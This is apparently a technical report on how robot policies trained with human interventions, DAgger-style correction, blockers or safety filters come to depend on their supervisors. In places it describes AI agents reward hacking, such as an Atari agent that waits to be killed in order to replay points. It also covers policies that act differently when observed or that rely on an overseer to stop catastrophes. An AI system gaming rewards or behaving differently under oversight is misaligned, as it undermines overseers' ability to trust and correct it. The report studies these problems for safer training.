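# Learning from supervisors in robot training: how the presence of a human teacher can become part of the learned behaviour

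## How people train robots, and what it means to depend on the supervisor

In robot learning, a robot acquires a skill from recorded experience, whereas earlier robots followed a program written by an engineer. A person usually helps by showing the robot the task by remote control, watching it practise, taking over when it goes wrong, stopping it before it breaks something, or judging whether it succeeded. Research papers call this person an operator, an expert, a teacher or the human in the loop. This report uses *supervisor* for all of these roles. In most projects the supervisor is present only during training, and the finished robot has to work without one.

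When a robot is trained with a person standing by, some of what it learns may depend on someone being there. It may get into trouble that a person always used to rescue it from, or move slowly when watched and fast when alone. Supervisor dependence is a general name for such cases. Describing an ordinary training session will introduce nearly all the terms needed to define it.

### One training session

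Several groups have trained robot arms on tasks like pushing a plug into a socket. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm to take a USB connector lying loose on a table and insert it into a computer motherboard. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, had an arm route a string of lights and plug it in. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, used two arms and a phone charger. Their algorithms differ, but the training sessions go through much the same stages.

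The session trains a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions, sometimes forces) to what it does. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of picking action a in situation s. The policy may be a small network for a single task, but increasingly it is a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Many of these models output a short sequence of future actions at once, called an "action chunk", as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve through their own experience.

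Before practice starts, Luo, Xu and colleagues need a success signal, because nothing in the arm detects when a plug is properly seated. They spend about five minutes moving the robot by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls it through a device such as a joystick, a second arm or a headset. They collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure and train an image classifier on them. During practice, the robot receives a reward when the classifier detects that the plug is in, and nothing otherwise. The classifier is right more than 95% of the time on test images, so a few errors enter the training.

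The supervisor then records *demonstrations*, which are whole performances of the task under human control. Luo, Xu and colleagues use 20 to 30 of them. The direct way to learn from these is *imitation learning*, in which the computer adjusts the policy to give more probability to the action a_h that the human took in each recorded situation s. In symbols, training raises log π(a_h | s). The method's weakness is that small errors compound. If the gripper drifts to a spot that no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good action available. The robotics company Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but that it is very hard to make it succeed every time this way.

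So the policy starts making its own attempts while the supervisor watches with one hand on the controls. The plug catches on the rim of the socket and the arm keeps pushing. The supervisor takes over, backs the plug off, straightens it, and either finishes the job or gives control back. A period in which the supervisor takes control from the policy mid-attempt is called an *intervention*. In Dong and colleagues' set-up, the person's commands automatically override the policy's, and can replace a few actions inside a chunk while leaving the rest of the chunk unchanged.

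*OopsieRecover* (2026), a method for learning from corrections, divides an intervention into three phases: the steps just before the human takes over, the steps under human control, and the steps after the policy resumes. The steps before the takeover hold evidence of what was going wrong. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, divides the human-controlled phase into an "adaptation stage" and the recovery itself. During the adaptation stage, the operator has to match their own posture to the robot's, and tends to hesitate or pull the hand back before making any progress.

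At every step the computer stores a record (s, a, r, s′) of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. The recorded action is the one the arm carried out, whoever commanded it. Luo, Xu and colleagues keep two stores. The first starts with the demonstrations and also receives every human-controlled step from the interventions. The second receives every step taken during practice, including the human-controlled ones. Each round of learning draws equally from both stores.

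The last stage is the update. Imitation is again possible, with the interventions as extra lessons. The three plug-inserting systems use *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Beside the policy, the computer trains a *value function*, or *critic*: Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future reward to expect after action a in situation s. Since the only reward comes at the very end, the critic has to work out the worth of an early movement from its estimate for the movement after it. For each stored step the computer forms a number known as the Bellman target,

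r + γQ(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) towards it. In words, the worth of an action is the reward that arrives at once, plus the discounted worth of the next situation s′ when the robot takes action a′ there. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. Suppose a seated plug earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the arm takes ten actions a second. The final push then has a value of 1, and a movement made fifty steps earlier, on a path that reliably succeeds, has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Credit for success spreads backwards through the attempt in this way, and the policy shifts towards actions with high values.

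The stored action a may be the supervisor's, but Luo, Xu and colleagues take the next action a′ in the target from the current policy. This makes their method *off-policy*, meaning that it evaluates one policy from data that another produced. *On-policy* methods evaluate the behaviour actually carried out. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train a large vision-language-action model with a value function that is closer to on-policy. They fit it to the outcomes that followed in the data, which come from a mixture of human behaviour and earlier versions of the policy, so the learned value describes that mixture.

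The cycle then repeats with the new policy, and the supervisor steps in less and less. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the intervention rate fell to zero after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data across tasks. Each policy then succeeded in all 30 attempts.

Training with interventions has become a normal stage in preparing vision-language-action models. *HELP* (2026) describes a routine in which two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over remotely, while the other walks the floor, calls for takeovers and resets the scene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, used a round of human interventions to train its policies before any reinforcement learning, and all three reinforcement learning methods it compared began from that same starting point. Both accounts come from groups that build such systems, so they are better evidence of the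 scale of the practice than of how common it is across the field.

### Mixed behaviour

While the session lasts, the arm does not follow the policy alone. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, express what it does follow in one line. Write π for the policy, π_h for the supervisor's way of acting, and I(s) for the decision to intervene, which is 1 if the supervisor takes over in situation s and 0 if not. The behaviour that generates the data is then

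π_mix(a | s) = (1 − I(s)) π(a | s) + I(s) π_h(a | s)

Because I(s) is either 0 or 1, the robot executes the supervisor's action if the supervisor intervenes and the policy's action otherwise. The result is *mixed behaviour*, what the robot and the supervisor do together during training. At deployment I(s) is 0 in every state, so only π chooses the actions. Peng and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that performs well at test time without human involvement, and Zhao and colleagues switch interventions off before they measure anything.

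The human part of the mixture can be large. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that interventions made up an average of 34.3% of the robot's training steps over five tasks with HIL-SERL, the method of Luo, Xu and colleagues. The double storage described above raises the human share of each update further. If half of each batch comes from a store that holds only human actions, and a third of the other half is human too, then about two thirds of the examples in an average update show a person's actions. The intervention rate also varies widely by task. Zhao and colleagues report 12.2% for the phone charger and 65.3% for aligning a piece of cloth on a frame, though the finished policies had success rates of 100% and 90%.

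The supervisor also does not step in at random. *MILE* (2025), one of the few attempts to model the decision to intervene, assumes that the operator may take over at any time step. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined when people actually do so. Eight participants familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect. The human steps in the data therefore cluster around moments when the policy does badly, and the policy will later have to handle those moments by itself.

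### A definition of supervisor dependence

Every such robot has two success rates. The *mixed success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed with a supervisor ready to intervene. The *autonomous success rate* is the share of attempts the policy completes with no human action during the attempt. The mixed rate is nearly always higher early in training, but the gap proves little by itself. People are better than half-trained robots at plugging things in, so a supervisor who does the difficult part will raise the mixed rate whatever the policy has learned.

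Supervisor dependence is narrower than this gap. A policy depends on the supervisor if it performs worse, or behaves differently, without the supervisor *because of how supervision entered its training*. Identifying that cause calls for a comparison. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts with a supervisor at hand and in 60 alone. The team trains it again with the same robot, hours and amount of help, but changes one thing about the supervision, for example by scoring every rescued attempt as a failure. The new policy reaches 95 with the supervisor and 80 alone. Of the original 35-point gap, 20 points came from how the training had treated the rescues. The other 15 may come from ordinary weakness or from another feature of the supervision that the team didn't change.

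The sensible comparison is between two ways of supervising, not between training with a supervisor and training without one, because a policy can get most of its skill from supervision and still pick up a flaw from it. In a simulated driving task, with a trained program standing in for the human expert, Peng and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced hardly any useful behaviour in 40,000 steps, while all the methods with interventions made progress.

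The words "behaves differently" also cover cases where the supervisor never intervenes. A supervisor might sit beside the robot and do nothing, so that I(s) is 0 throughout. The policy and the task are then the same as in an empty room, so if the arm moves differently, something in its observations must distinguish the two situations. A *presence cue* is anything that indicates to the robot whether a supervisor is present or in control, such as a face in the camera image or a shadow on the table. A policy that responds to such a cue is dependent even if its success rate hardly changes.

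Robotics papers often use "reliance" on humans in another sense, to mean how much human labour a robot needs. *ALOE* (2026) lists its reliance on human supervision during real-world attempts as a limitation, because training still takes up people's time. *ARMADA* (2025), which lets several robots share human help, holds that reliance should decline as the policy improves, and reports that the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation. This reduces labour costs, but it is weaker evidence about causal dependence, because a person was still on call in every round and we cannot tell from the figure what the robot would have done with nobody there.

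### What dependence is not

When a robot fails without its supervisor, the most common reason is that it lacks the necessary skill. An arm whose cameras are too coarse to show a one-millimetre offset will miss the socket however it was supervised. But if a robot cannot free a jammed plug because a supervisor always freed it first, supervision caused the missing skill, and the failure counts as dependence. Two robots can therefore fail in exactly the same way, with only one failure counting as dependence, because the causes differ.

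A policy that has overfitted to a room relies on incidental features of the place where it trained, such as the position of a lamp. It fails when those features change, whether or not a supervisor is present. Robots can also overfit to their own bodies. *ROVE* warns that with little data a humanoid's policy may come to rely on brittle details of its joint positions, and it randomly withholds or disturbs that information during training to prevent this. The supervisor is also part of the room. To separate overfitting to the room from dependence on the supervisor, an experimenter has to change the furniture with the supervisor present, and then remove the supervisor without moving the furniture.

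In reward hacking, a policy collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Peng and colleagues mention agents that find a loophole to finish the task. One of the reward rules in Dong and colleagues' experiments detects candies in a scoop by pixel colour, so a policy that produced the right colours by other means would earn the same reward. This trick would still work after everyone had left, because it exploits the detector. Reward hacking and dependence on the supervisor overlap when the supervisor is the source of the reward, or when a human rescue triggers the success signal and earns the policy a reward.

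Deliberate deception is a much stronger claim than any of these. It would require the robot to represent what the supervisor believes and choose its actions to make that belief false. Supervisor dependence requires only that the supervisor's presence during training shaped what the robot learned. An arm that slows down whenever a hand rests on the controller may only have learned a correlation in its training data. Different behaviour under observation is consistent with deception, but it is far from enough to establish it.

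### Hard cases

Some robots are designed to ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts whether a robot's next actions are likely to fail and, if so, asks a human to intervene. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists it among systems that allocate operators or call on them only when necessary. Such a robot does worse alone, but its designers planned for a person to be there at deployment, so it is fair to compare the human help it had in training with the help it will have in use. The robot becomes dependent when it asks for help it doesn't need. If a call for help always led to success in training, the policy may learn to call in situations it could have managed, and a test that leaves some calls unanswered would expose this. The robot also counts as dependent if its owner runs it at night with nobody to answer.

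The helper may be software, such as the module that Deng and colleagues train to detect when the robot has stopped making progress and supply corrective actions. In their formulation, the module stays active at deployment. Because it ships with the robot and no human acts during the attempt, its corrections count towards the autonomous success rate. The underlying policy may well be weak without the module, but it would then depend on a component of the robot rather than on a human supervisor.

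Peng and colleagues trained one mobile robot to make an emergency stop when a person suddenly jumps into its path, and another to follow a person at a distance and halt when the person halts. Both robots correctly behave differently when someone is there, because a person in the path is part of the task. Whether that person is also a teacher should not affect how fast the robot drives. This could be tested by replacing the supervisor with a bystander who stands at the same distance and moves in the same way. If the robot brakes equally for both, it is responding to a person. If it brakes only for the person with the controller, it has learned something about supervision, and this dependence is dangerous because it leaves bystanders unprotected.

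Finally, some tasks need two agents. A robot that holds one end of a long table cannot carry the table alone, however it is trained, so its failure to do so is no sign of dependence on a supervisor. *Learning to Assist* (2026) is about vision-language-action models for this kind of joint work with people. A task that needs two arms may not need a human partner. In the experiments of Luo, Xu and colleagues, for example, a pair of robot arms fits a timing belt over its pulleys without one. In collaborative training, the partner and the supervisor are often the same person, who may quietly compensate for the robot's mistakes while carrying their end. Testing the robot with a new partner, who is competent at the task but took no part in the training, separates the two roles. The robot depends on its old teacher if it works only with them, but not if it works about as well with the newcomer.

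The cases show that "without the supervisor" in the definition means without whatever help, presence or particular habits of the supervisor were part of training but will be absent in deployment. People who are part of the task itself, whether as partners, bystanders or staff on call, will still be there.

### The routes to dependence

A robot's policy can come to depend on its supervisor in several ways. A careful supervisor may keep the robot out of situations it will later have to face. When a human rescues the robot, the value function may credit the success to the robot's own actions. If corrections count as penalties, the robot may learn to avoid being corrected without fixing the fault. If it can detect whether the supervisor is present, it may learn to act differently in each case. A robot that learns by imitation may copy decisions based on knowledge only the human had, or movements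 that suited only the human's controls. When the reward consists of a person's praise and blame, the robot may learn to do what pleases that person while they are watching.

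## Situations the robot never meets while a supervisor is in charge

Whoever controls the robot during training determines which situations it encounters. A supervisor who demonstrates a task well keeps the robot out of trouble, so the robot has very few recorded examples of things going wrong to learn from.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program, which stood in for a human supervisor. The planner always jumped over obstacles from well back. The copy sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because no recording showed what to do from there. More recordings of the planner didn't help, since they only showed more jumps from well back.

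### How small errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much this gap in training can harm performance. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete failure. The policy copies the supervisor but picks a wrong action with average probability ε in the situations the supervisor visits.

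The chance of at least one mistake in an attempt is then at most Tε. The error rate ε describes only the demonstrated situations, which the robot may leave after its first mistake, so in the worst case the policy does everything wrong from then on and pays 1 for every remaining step. At most T steps remain, which limits the average extra cost per attempt to

Tε × T = T²ε

If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes a mistake in at most one attempt in ten, but a mistake at the start can ruin all 100 steps, so the average extra cost can reach 10. If mistakes are spread evenly over the attempt, the extra cost is about half that, because later mistakes ruin fewer steps. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the extra term reaches the full T²ε, so no smaller bound holds for every task.

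Now suppose the policy has the same error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. To find the extra cost, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell imagine a series of shared attempts in which the policy controls the first t steps and the supervisor controls the rest. At t = 0 the supervisor does everything, and at t = T the policy does. Each increase in t hands one more step to the policy. This matters only if the policy errs on that step, which happens with probability ε on average. The damage is then at most u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the supervisor takes over straight afterwards. Adding up T such changes gives

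extra cost ≤ uTε

If a wrong action adds 1 to the total loss before the robot recovers (u = 1), the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. If it adds 10, the bound is 1. If nobody can undo the mistake, as when the robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again. Training a policy on its own situations therefore helps most where recovery is easy. The policy also has to reach the low error rate in those situations, which may be harder because they are more varied than those in a good demonstration and change whenever the policy does.

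### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the supervisor's answers in situations that the policy itself brings about:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot runs the task under shared control. At each step it executes the supervisor's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise.
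3. For every situation along the way, the supervisor supplies the action they would have taken, even where the robot did something else.
4. The computer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 2 with a smaller β.

The supervisor's share of control, β, starts at 1 and may, for example, halve each round. Starting high spares the supervisor from labelling the useless situations that a very bad early policy would get into. At the end, the designers keep the policy that did best on validation.

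When β is large, the data still come from a mix of the supervisor's behaviour and the policy's. Ross and colleagues show that the distribution of situations in a round can differ from what the policy would meet alone by up to 2Tβ, where T is the number of steps in the task. The largest possible difference is 2, so for a 100-step task this bound guarantees nothing until β falls below 0.01. Halving β each round brings it below that level in the eighth round, while cutting it by a tenth each round takes until the 45th. The requirement is strict because even at β = 0.01 the supervisor still acts about once per attempt, and one correct action can be enough to prevent a fall. In practice, the version that often worked best gave the supervisor no control after the first round.

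In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all so similar. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. The person, the track and the type of controller were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the situations in which the person gave steering answers. The falls under plain copying therefore fit the definition of supervisor dependence.

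### Letting the supervisor decide when to take over

In DAgger, the supervisor has the awkward task of steering a car that ignores their commands or obeys them on only some steps. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by reacting to what the vehicle does. If it seems to respond late, they may overcorrect, and the policy then learns from poor steering commands. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous.

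In their human-gated version, the supervisor takes over when they judge the situation unsafe and keeps uninterrupted control until the car is safe again. The computer records the supervisor's actions only during these recoveries, adds them to the original demonstrations and trains the next policy. Present-day robot training uses essentially the same intervention loop but adds reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues list the human-gated version as a forerunner of their own system, along with ThriftyDAgger, which bases the decision to intervene on novelty and risk.

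Kelly and colleagues tested the methods by having a car weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded human actions, and each method then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control, and they suspect that the apparent lag made the human's answers worse. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the copying policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. Because the tests used only five obstacle layouts, Kelly and colleagues treat this as a reason for further testing, not a firm result. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) also reports that combining demonstrations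 with interventions taught a policy faster, and from less data, than ordinary supervised learning.

With a human gate, a careful supervisor takes over early, so the data contain recoveries from mild trouble and hardly any from serious trouble. Kelly and colleagues trained a policy made up of several neural networks and used the disagreement among them as a measure of doubt. They recorded the level of doubt whenever the human took over and averaged the last quarter of these readings to get a threshold. When the finished policy started from positions above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as from positions below it, and left the road about 20 times as often. The policy was therefore weakest in the kind of place where a supervisor would normally have stepped in, though missing data may not explain the whole difference, because some of those positions are probably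 harder for any driver.

HG-DAgger also discards every stretch in which the supervisor does nothing. *MILE* uses these stretches too, on the grounds that a supervisor who does not intervene has judged the robot's actions good enough. In four simulated tasks with simulated supervisors, it matched or beat HG-DAgger with the same number of interventions. MILE gets more training data from each session, but it cannot provide data on situations that never arose in the session.

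### When plain copying is enough

Later theory weakened the case against plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that in the worst case, neither DAgger nor any other method that consults the supervisor during practice can improve on copying. This is expected from the factor u, since consulting the supervisor helps little when nobody can repair a mistake.

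Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the quadratic growth disappears. They bound δ, the share of attempts in which the policy departs from the supervisor at any point. Each such attempt adds at most T to the loss, so the average added loss is at most Tδ. The older argument started from the error rate per step, ε. Every mistake could fall in a different attempt, so δ could be as large as Tε. Foster and colleagues analyse whole attempts instead, and under their conditions the limit on δ depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of policies the network could represent, but not on the length of the task. In the example, δ is at most 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps then raises the bound from 10 to 20, whereas T²ε would rise to 40.

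This result requires training to maximise log π(a_h | s), which is already a common choice. The same network must act at every step and be able to represent the supervisor's behaviour exactly, and the supervisor must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the supervisor acts partly at random, the policy's shortfall can again grow quadratically with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the supervisors, and found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

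The kart and Mario experiments probably fall outside these conditions. The kart's controller was a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image, so it was unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly. The Mario planner could use the game's internal state, while the controller trained to imitate it had only features of the image. Human supervisors of real robots also tend to know more than the robot can observe, and their actions vary from one attempt to the next. Foster and colleagues suspect that the practical benefits of interactive training come from factors their assumptions leave out, including exploration and the limits of what a network can represent.

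Robots pose a further problem because their actions are usually continuous quantities such as joint speeds. A copied speed is nearly always slightly off, so the policy departs from the supervisor in practically every attempt, δ is close to 1, and the bound Tδ is no longer useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that on some tasks, a smooth, deterministic copy makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in T, which is much worse than quadratic. This can happen even when the machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away quickly, and the supervisor acts smoothly and predictably.

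The proof uses two machines, each with its own supervisor. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the machines apart, but each supervisor's corrections steady their own machine and would destabilise the other. A policy that copies the demonstrations well will therefore destabilise at least one of the machines. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

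The result does not apply to some common techniques. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain copying, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the machine is unstable by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in errors on some tasks. These are worst cases, and the simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' tests had continuous actions but showed no such growth. Very tidy demonstrations may therefore be a poor choice for a supervisor. Starting some of them with the plug crooked or the gripper off-centre gives the policy more examples of the corrections it will need to make.

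### A supervisor who blocks every disaster

Demonstrators are good at the task, so their data contains no disasters. A supervisor may also keep disasters out on purpose, by stopping the robot just before it does harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied this with programs that learned to play Atari games through reinforcement learning.

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the program chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at normal speed. The researchers had to define the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen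 in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In each case, changing the action at the last moment was enough to prevent the catastrophe.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the programs still learned to play well. Without oversight, each game had produced more than ten thousand catastrophes. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, but only after the Blocker was retrained. After 16 million frames with the first Blocker, the program learned to wait in the top right corner to be killed, in a position unlike those in the Blocker's training examples. Dying at the right time let it replay part of the first level, which earned more points than going on. Correcting wrong labels took 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

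In a comparison run, Saunders and colleagues also had a person block the program's catastrophes at first, then removed the blocking and kept only the penalties. The program learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them altogether.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a program that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe behind the Blocker. It did so 0.012 times per episode, or about once every 80 episodes. When they stopped further learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and when they also made the program always take its most probable action, it fell to 0. When the program always took its most probable action but kept learning, the rate was 0.079, so random choices were not the main cause. The likely explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later updates overwrite something a network has learned. A program that avoids the forbidden zone gets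 no new examples of the penalty, so it can stop avoiding the zone. In one trained network, the probability of the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3.

Whether one can remove the Blocker therefore depends on whether the policy keeps learning. If a frozen policy never attempts a catastrophe, the Blocker never intervenes, and the policy should play the same without it, at least in a game this simple. A policy that keeps learning may start to need the Blocker again. Saunders and colleagues' scheme avoids the problem by making the Blocker a permanent part of the system.

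### Training behind a safety filter

Engineers often use a *safety filter* to do the blocking. This software checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it cannot certify as safe. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for instance, the filter searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one. If it finds none, it switches to a separate fallback policy.

A policy can come to depend on a safety filter much as it can on a person. For example, a mobile robot might always drive at full speed towards a staircase because the filter always brakes in time. This is fast and safe while the filter is on, but without it the robot would drive down the stairs. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained with a filter may perform badly without it.

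Part of the risk comes from what the computer stores. In on-policy learning, it has to store the action the policy proposed, even if the robot carried out a different one. The reckless command is then recorded with the safe result, an error that can also arise when a human rescues the robot. Off-policy methods can instead store the filter's action and treat the filter as an expert to learn from. According to the paper, another change to the training can reduce dependence on the filter, and this dependence does no harm as long as the filter stays on, which is the assumption in the paper's own evaluation.

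More recent work mostly accepts this assumption and examines whether the filter makes the policy worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes a common belief that it does, and earlier reports of policies that kept attempting unsafe actions because they had no information about the filter. It proves that a policy trained with a filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. The guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't cover what would happen if the filter failed.

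*Turning Safety into Competence* also keeps the same filter in training and in use, and treats this as essential. Its policies learn from the consequences of being overridden to avoid unnecessary overrides. Removing the filter should affect a policy less if it seldom triggers it, but the few remaining overrides may be the ones that prevent a crash. Only a trial without the filter, in simulation or somewhere a crash would be harmless, can show whether they are.

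### Is this just a shortage of data?

Every learned system does badly where it has few examples, so one could call this an ordinary data problem. The usual remedy, collecting more examples, works in many cases. If the task meets Foster and colleagues' conditions, more demonstrations of the usual kind are enough. If it doesn't, a team can start demonstrations from awkward positions, or let the policy make its own mistakes and record how a person corrects them. The stuck Mario needed examples from right next to an obstacle, and DAgger supplied them.

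But the extra data have to come from the missing situations, and the way a supervisor works can prevent that. Another hundred perfect laps would not have kept the kart on its track. Interventions also become rarer as the policy improves. In Kelly and colleagues' last round, HG-DAgger collected fewer human actions than planned because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations. Saunders and colleagues' Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. With an untrained program, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and they calculated that a person who took 0.8 seconds over each observation could collect enough examples in about four hours. With a program that already avoided catastrophes, only one observation in 100,000 would be useful, and the job would take 110 days.

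Some situations are also too dangerous to create on purpose, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Simulation can supply some of them, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Mistakes do the most harm in tasks that involve people, but in 2017 Saunders and colleagues doubted that simulation would work for many of these tasks, since it would have to reproduce how people react to the machine.

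## When the robot gets credit for a human rescue

When a supervisor steps in after a mistake rather than before it, the robot's training experience includes both the mistake and the good outcome that follows. The robot can then learn to assign a high value to the mistake.

### The argument and its premises

The worry rests on five premises:

1. The robot makes a mistake.
2. The supervisor takes over and repairs it.
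3. The attempt succeeds and earns the reward.
4. Learning passes part of that reward back to the mistake.
5. The robot cannot yet make the repair itself.

If all five conditions hold, training raises the value of an action that will fail once the supervisor leaves. Mistakes, repairs and successes occur in every ordinary training session. The argument therefore depends on whether learning passes reward back to the mistake and whether the robot can make the repair itself.

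Suppose a robot can pick up a plug in two ways. A careful grasp leads to success in 70% of attempts. A sloppy grasp leaves the plug crooked, and the robot alone always fails from there. A supervisor who is present notices the crooked plug early and straightens it, and 95% of those attempts succeed. When the careful grasp fails, it fails at the last moment, too late for anyone to help. If someone supervises a share p of all attempts, the success rates in the training data are

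careful grasp: 0.70

sloppy grasp: 0.95p

The sloppy grasp does better when 0.95p > 0.70, or when p is above about 0.74. With a supervisor at every attempt, switching to the sloppy grasp raises the mixed success rate from 70% to 95%, which appears as an improvement on the training curve, but it lowers the autonomous success rate from 70% to zero.

The result depends on the assumption about late failures. If the supervisor could rescue half of the careful grasp's failures, the threshold would rise from 74% to 87.5% of attempts. If they could rescue more than five-sixths, the sloppy grasp would never win. The danger arises when the robot can choose between an action whose mistakes people spot early and fix easily and one whose failures nobody can fix.

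Discounting also offers some protection, because a rescue takes time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten actions a second, a rescue that delays success by three seconds multiplies the value of that success by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. This lowers the sloppy grasp's value to roughly 0.70 even under constant supervision, level with the careful grasp's. If the rescue is slower, the careful grasp has the higher value.

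### How the reward travels back

The most direct route is to train the critic on what eventually happened after each step, as Max-Q does (Wang and Wang, 2026). Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReF-HIL* that a later human recovery can then raise the values of the robot's earlier mistakes. Recap, the method behind Amin and colleagues' π*0.6, can have the same problem, because its values also describe a mix of robot and human behaviour. Such values may be accurate, and they mislead only when someone uses them to choose actions for a robot that will work alone.

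HIL-SERL, the method of Luo, Xu and colleagues, should be safer. Its Bellman target for the sloppy grasp is γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the situation with the crooked plug and a′ comes from the robot's current policy. If the robot would fail from s′, then Q(s′, a′) should be close to zero, and so should the value of the sloppy grasp, however well the supervisor's own action turned out.

But if the supervisor always takes over at s′, there is no record of what the robot's action would have led to. The critic's data for s′ contain only human actions, nearly all followed by success, so it has to extrapolate to value any other action. If it values the robot's action at 0.8, the sloppy grasp gets a value of about 0.79, higher than the careful grasp's 0.70. The error can persist until someone lets the robot act on its own with a crooked plug.

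Luo, Xu and colleagues warn supervisors against repeatedly giving long, sparse interventions that end in success, which fits this account. They say these interventions make the critic overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make learning unstable. Early on, the robot's actions differ most from the human's, so the critic has to extrapolate furthest. A long intervention that finishes the task also leaves no record that the robot would have failed on its own. Luo, Xu and colleagues offer the warning as practical advice and report no experiment that varies intervention length.

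Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this overestimation in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They trained a real robot arm on five tasks with HIL-SERL and examined attempts that succeeded after a human intervened. For the part of each attempt before the takeover where the robot seemed to be getting further from success, they compared the critic's values with the discounted reward that followed. The critic's values were too high on all five tasks, by an average of 0.019 to 0.114 depending on the task.

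These gaps look small, but they compare the critic's estimates with reward that a human rescue produced. The critic overrated the mistakes even when the rescue counted in their favour, and a robot on its own might have earned nothing from the same position. The measurement supports the claim that reward reaches the mistakes, but we can't tell from it how much of that reward the robot could have earned unaided.

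### When the credit is deserved

The argument fails if the robot learns to make the repair itself. Let q be the chance that the robot, working alone, succeeds after a sloppy grasp. Once q exceeds 0.70, the robot is right to prefer that grasp. A human intervention raises the value the robot assigns to a mistake, but it also demonstrates how to correct the mistake, so a value that is too high now may be accurate after another hour of practice.

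HIL-SERL's results are the best evidence for this more hopeful view. At first, Luo, Xu and colleagues took over infrequently but for long stretches, to show the robot how to finish from various situations. They moved to shorter corrections as it improved. They found that the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Their advice against long interventions therefore applies to continuing them as training progresses.

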